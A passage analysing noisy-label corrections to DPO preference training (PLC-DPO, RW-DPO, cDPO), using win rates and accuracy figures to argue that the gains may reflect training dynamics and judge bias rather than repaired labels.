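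One explanation is that the original labels already contain mistakes. In *PLC-DPO*, 22.9% of the UltraFeedback labels checked conflicted with a Skywork reward model's scores, and the method tended to give those labels higher flip weights. Its gains nearly disappeared on Nectar and ORPO-mix, which the paper describes as comparatively clean. Its win rate against DPO, averaged over several models and test sets, was 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 50.6% on Nectar and 50.2% on ORPO-mix.

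But the same Skywork model also judged the answers in most of these tests, so a method that moves toward its preferences will win more often, even if the labels Skywork disagrees with are correct. That can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred PLC-DPO's answers to DPO's (56.8% on 200 prompts and 61.3% on another 80).

The corrections, however, lowered accuracy on unaltered test labels. With no added flips, DPO scored 66.7%, RW-DPO 65.1% and PLC-DPO 64.0%. With 30% flips, DPO scored 65.3% and the two corrections about 61%, even though the judge rated their answers much better. If the corrections helped mainly by recovering the true preferences behind the labels, accuracy should have risen, unless many of the test labels are also wrong.

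Another explanation is that the corrections change how training proceeds, whether or not the labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues also measured win rates after one epoch, against the same two-epoch DPO model:

| Method | No flips added, one epoch | 30% flips, one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8% | 26.4% |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5% | 32.6% |
| RW-DPO | 48.8% | 31.6% |

With the original labels, one epoch of either correction was almost as good as two epochs of DPO. After one epoch, the corrections beat DPO by about 11 percentage points with the original labels but by only 5 or 6 with 30% flips. If the advantage came from repairing wrong labels, we would expect it to be larger with the added flips. After two epochs it was, at about 20 points compared with 3 or 4 for the original labels, probably because DPO had begun to learn the wrong labels.

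Both corrections weaken the labels that conflict most with the model's current scores, so the model's existing preferences can grow faster. This would help if those preferences are mostly good, as they may be in a model that has learned to follow instructions. It would also explain why PLC-DPO can succeed even if few of the pairs it corrects were flipped.

At a 10% flip rate, cDPO puts 10% of each label's weight on the reversed answer. PLC-DPO put an average of 11% there, but its win rate was 53.7%, compared with 43.9% for cDPO. Since the total correction was nearly the same, PLC-DPO probably did better because it concentrated the correction on pairs with low margins. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has found which labels are wrong.
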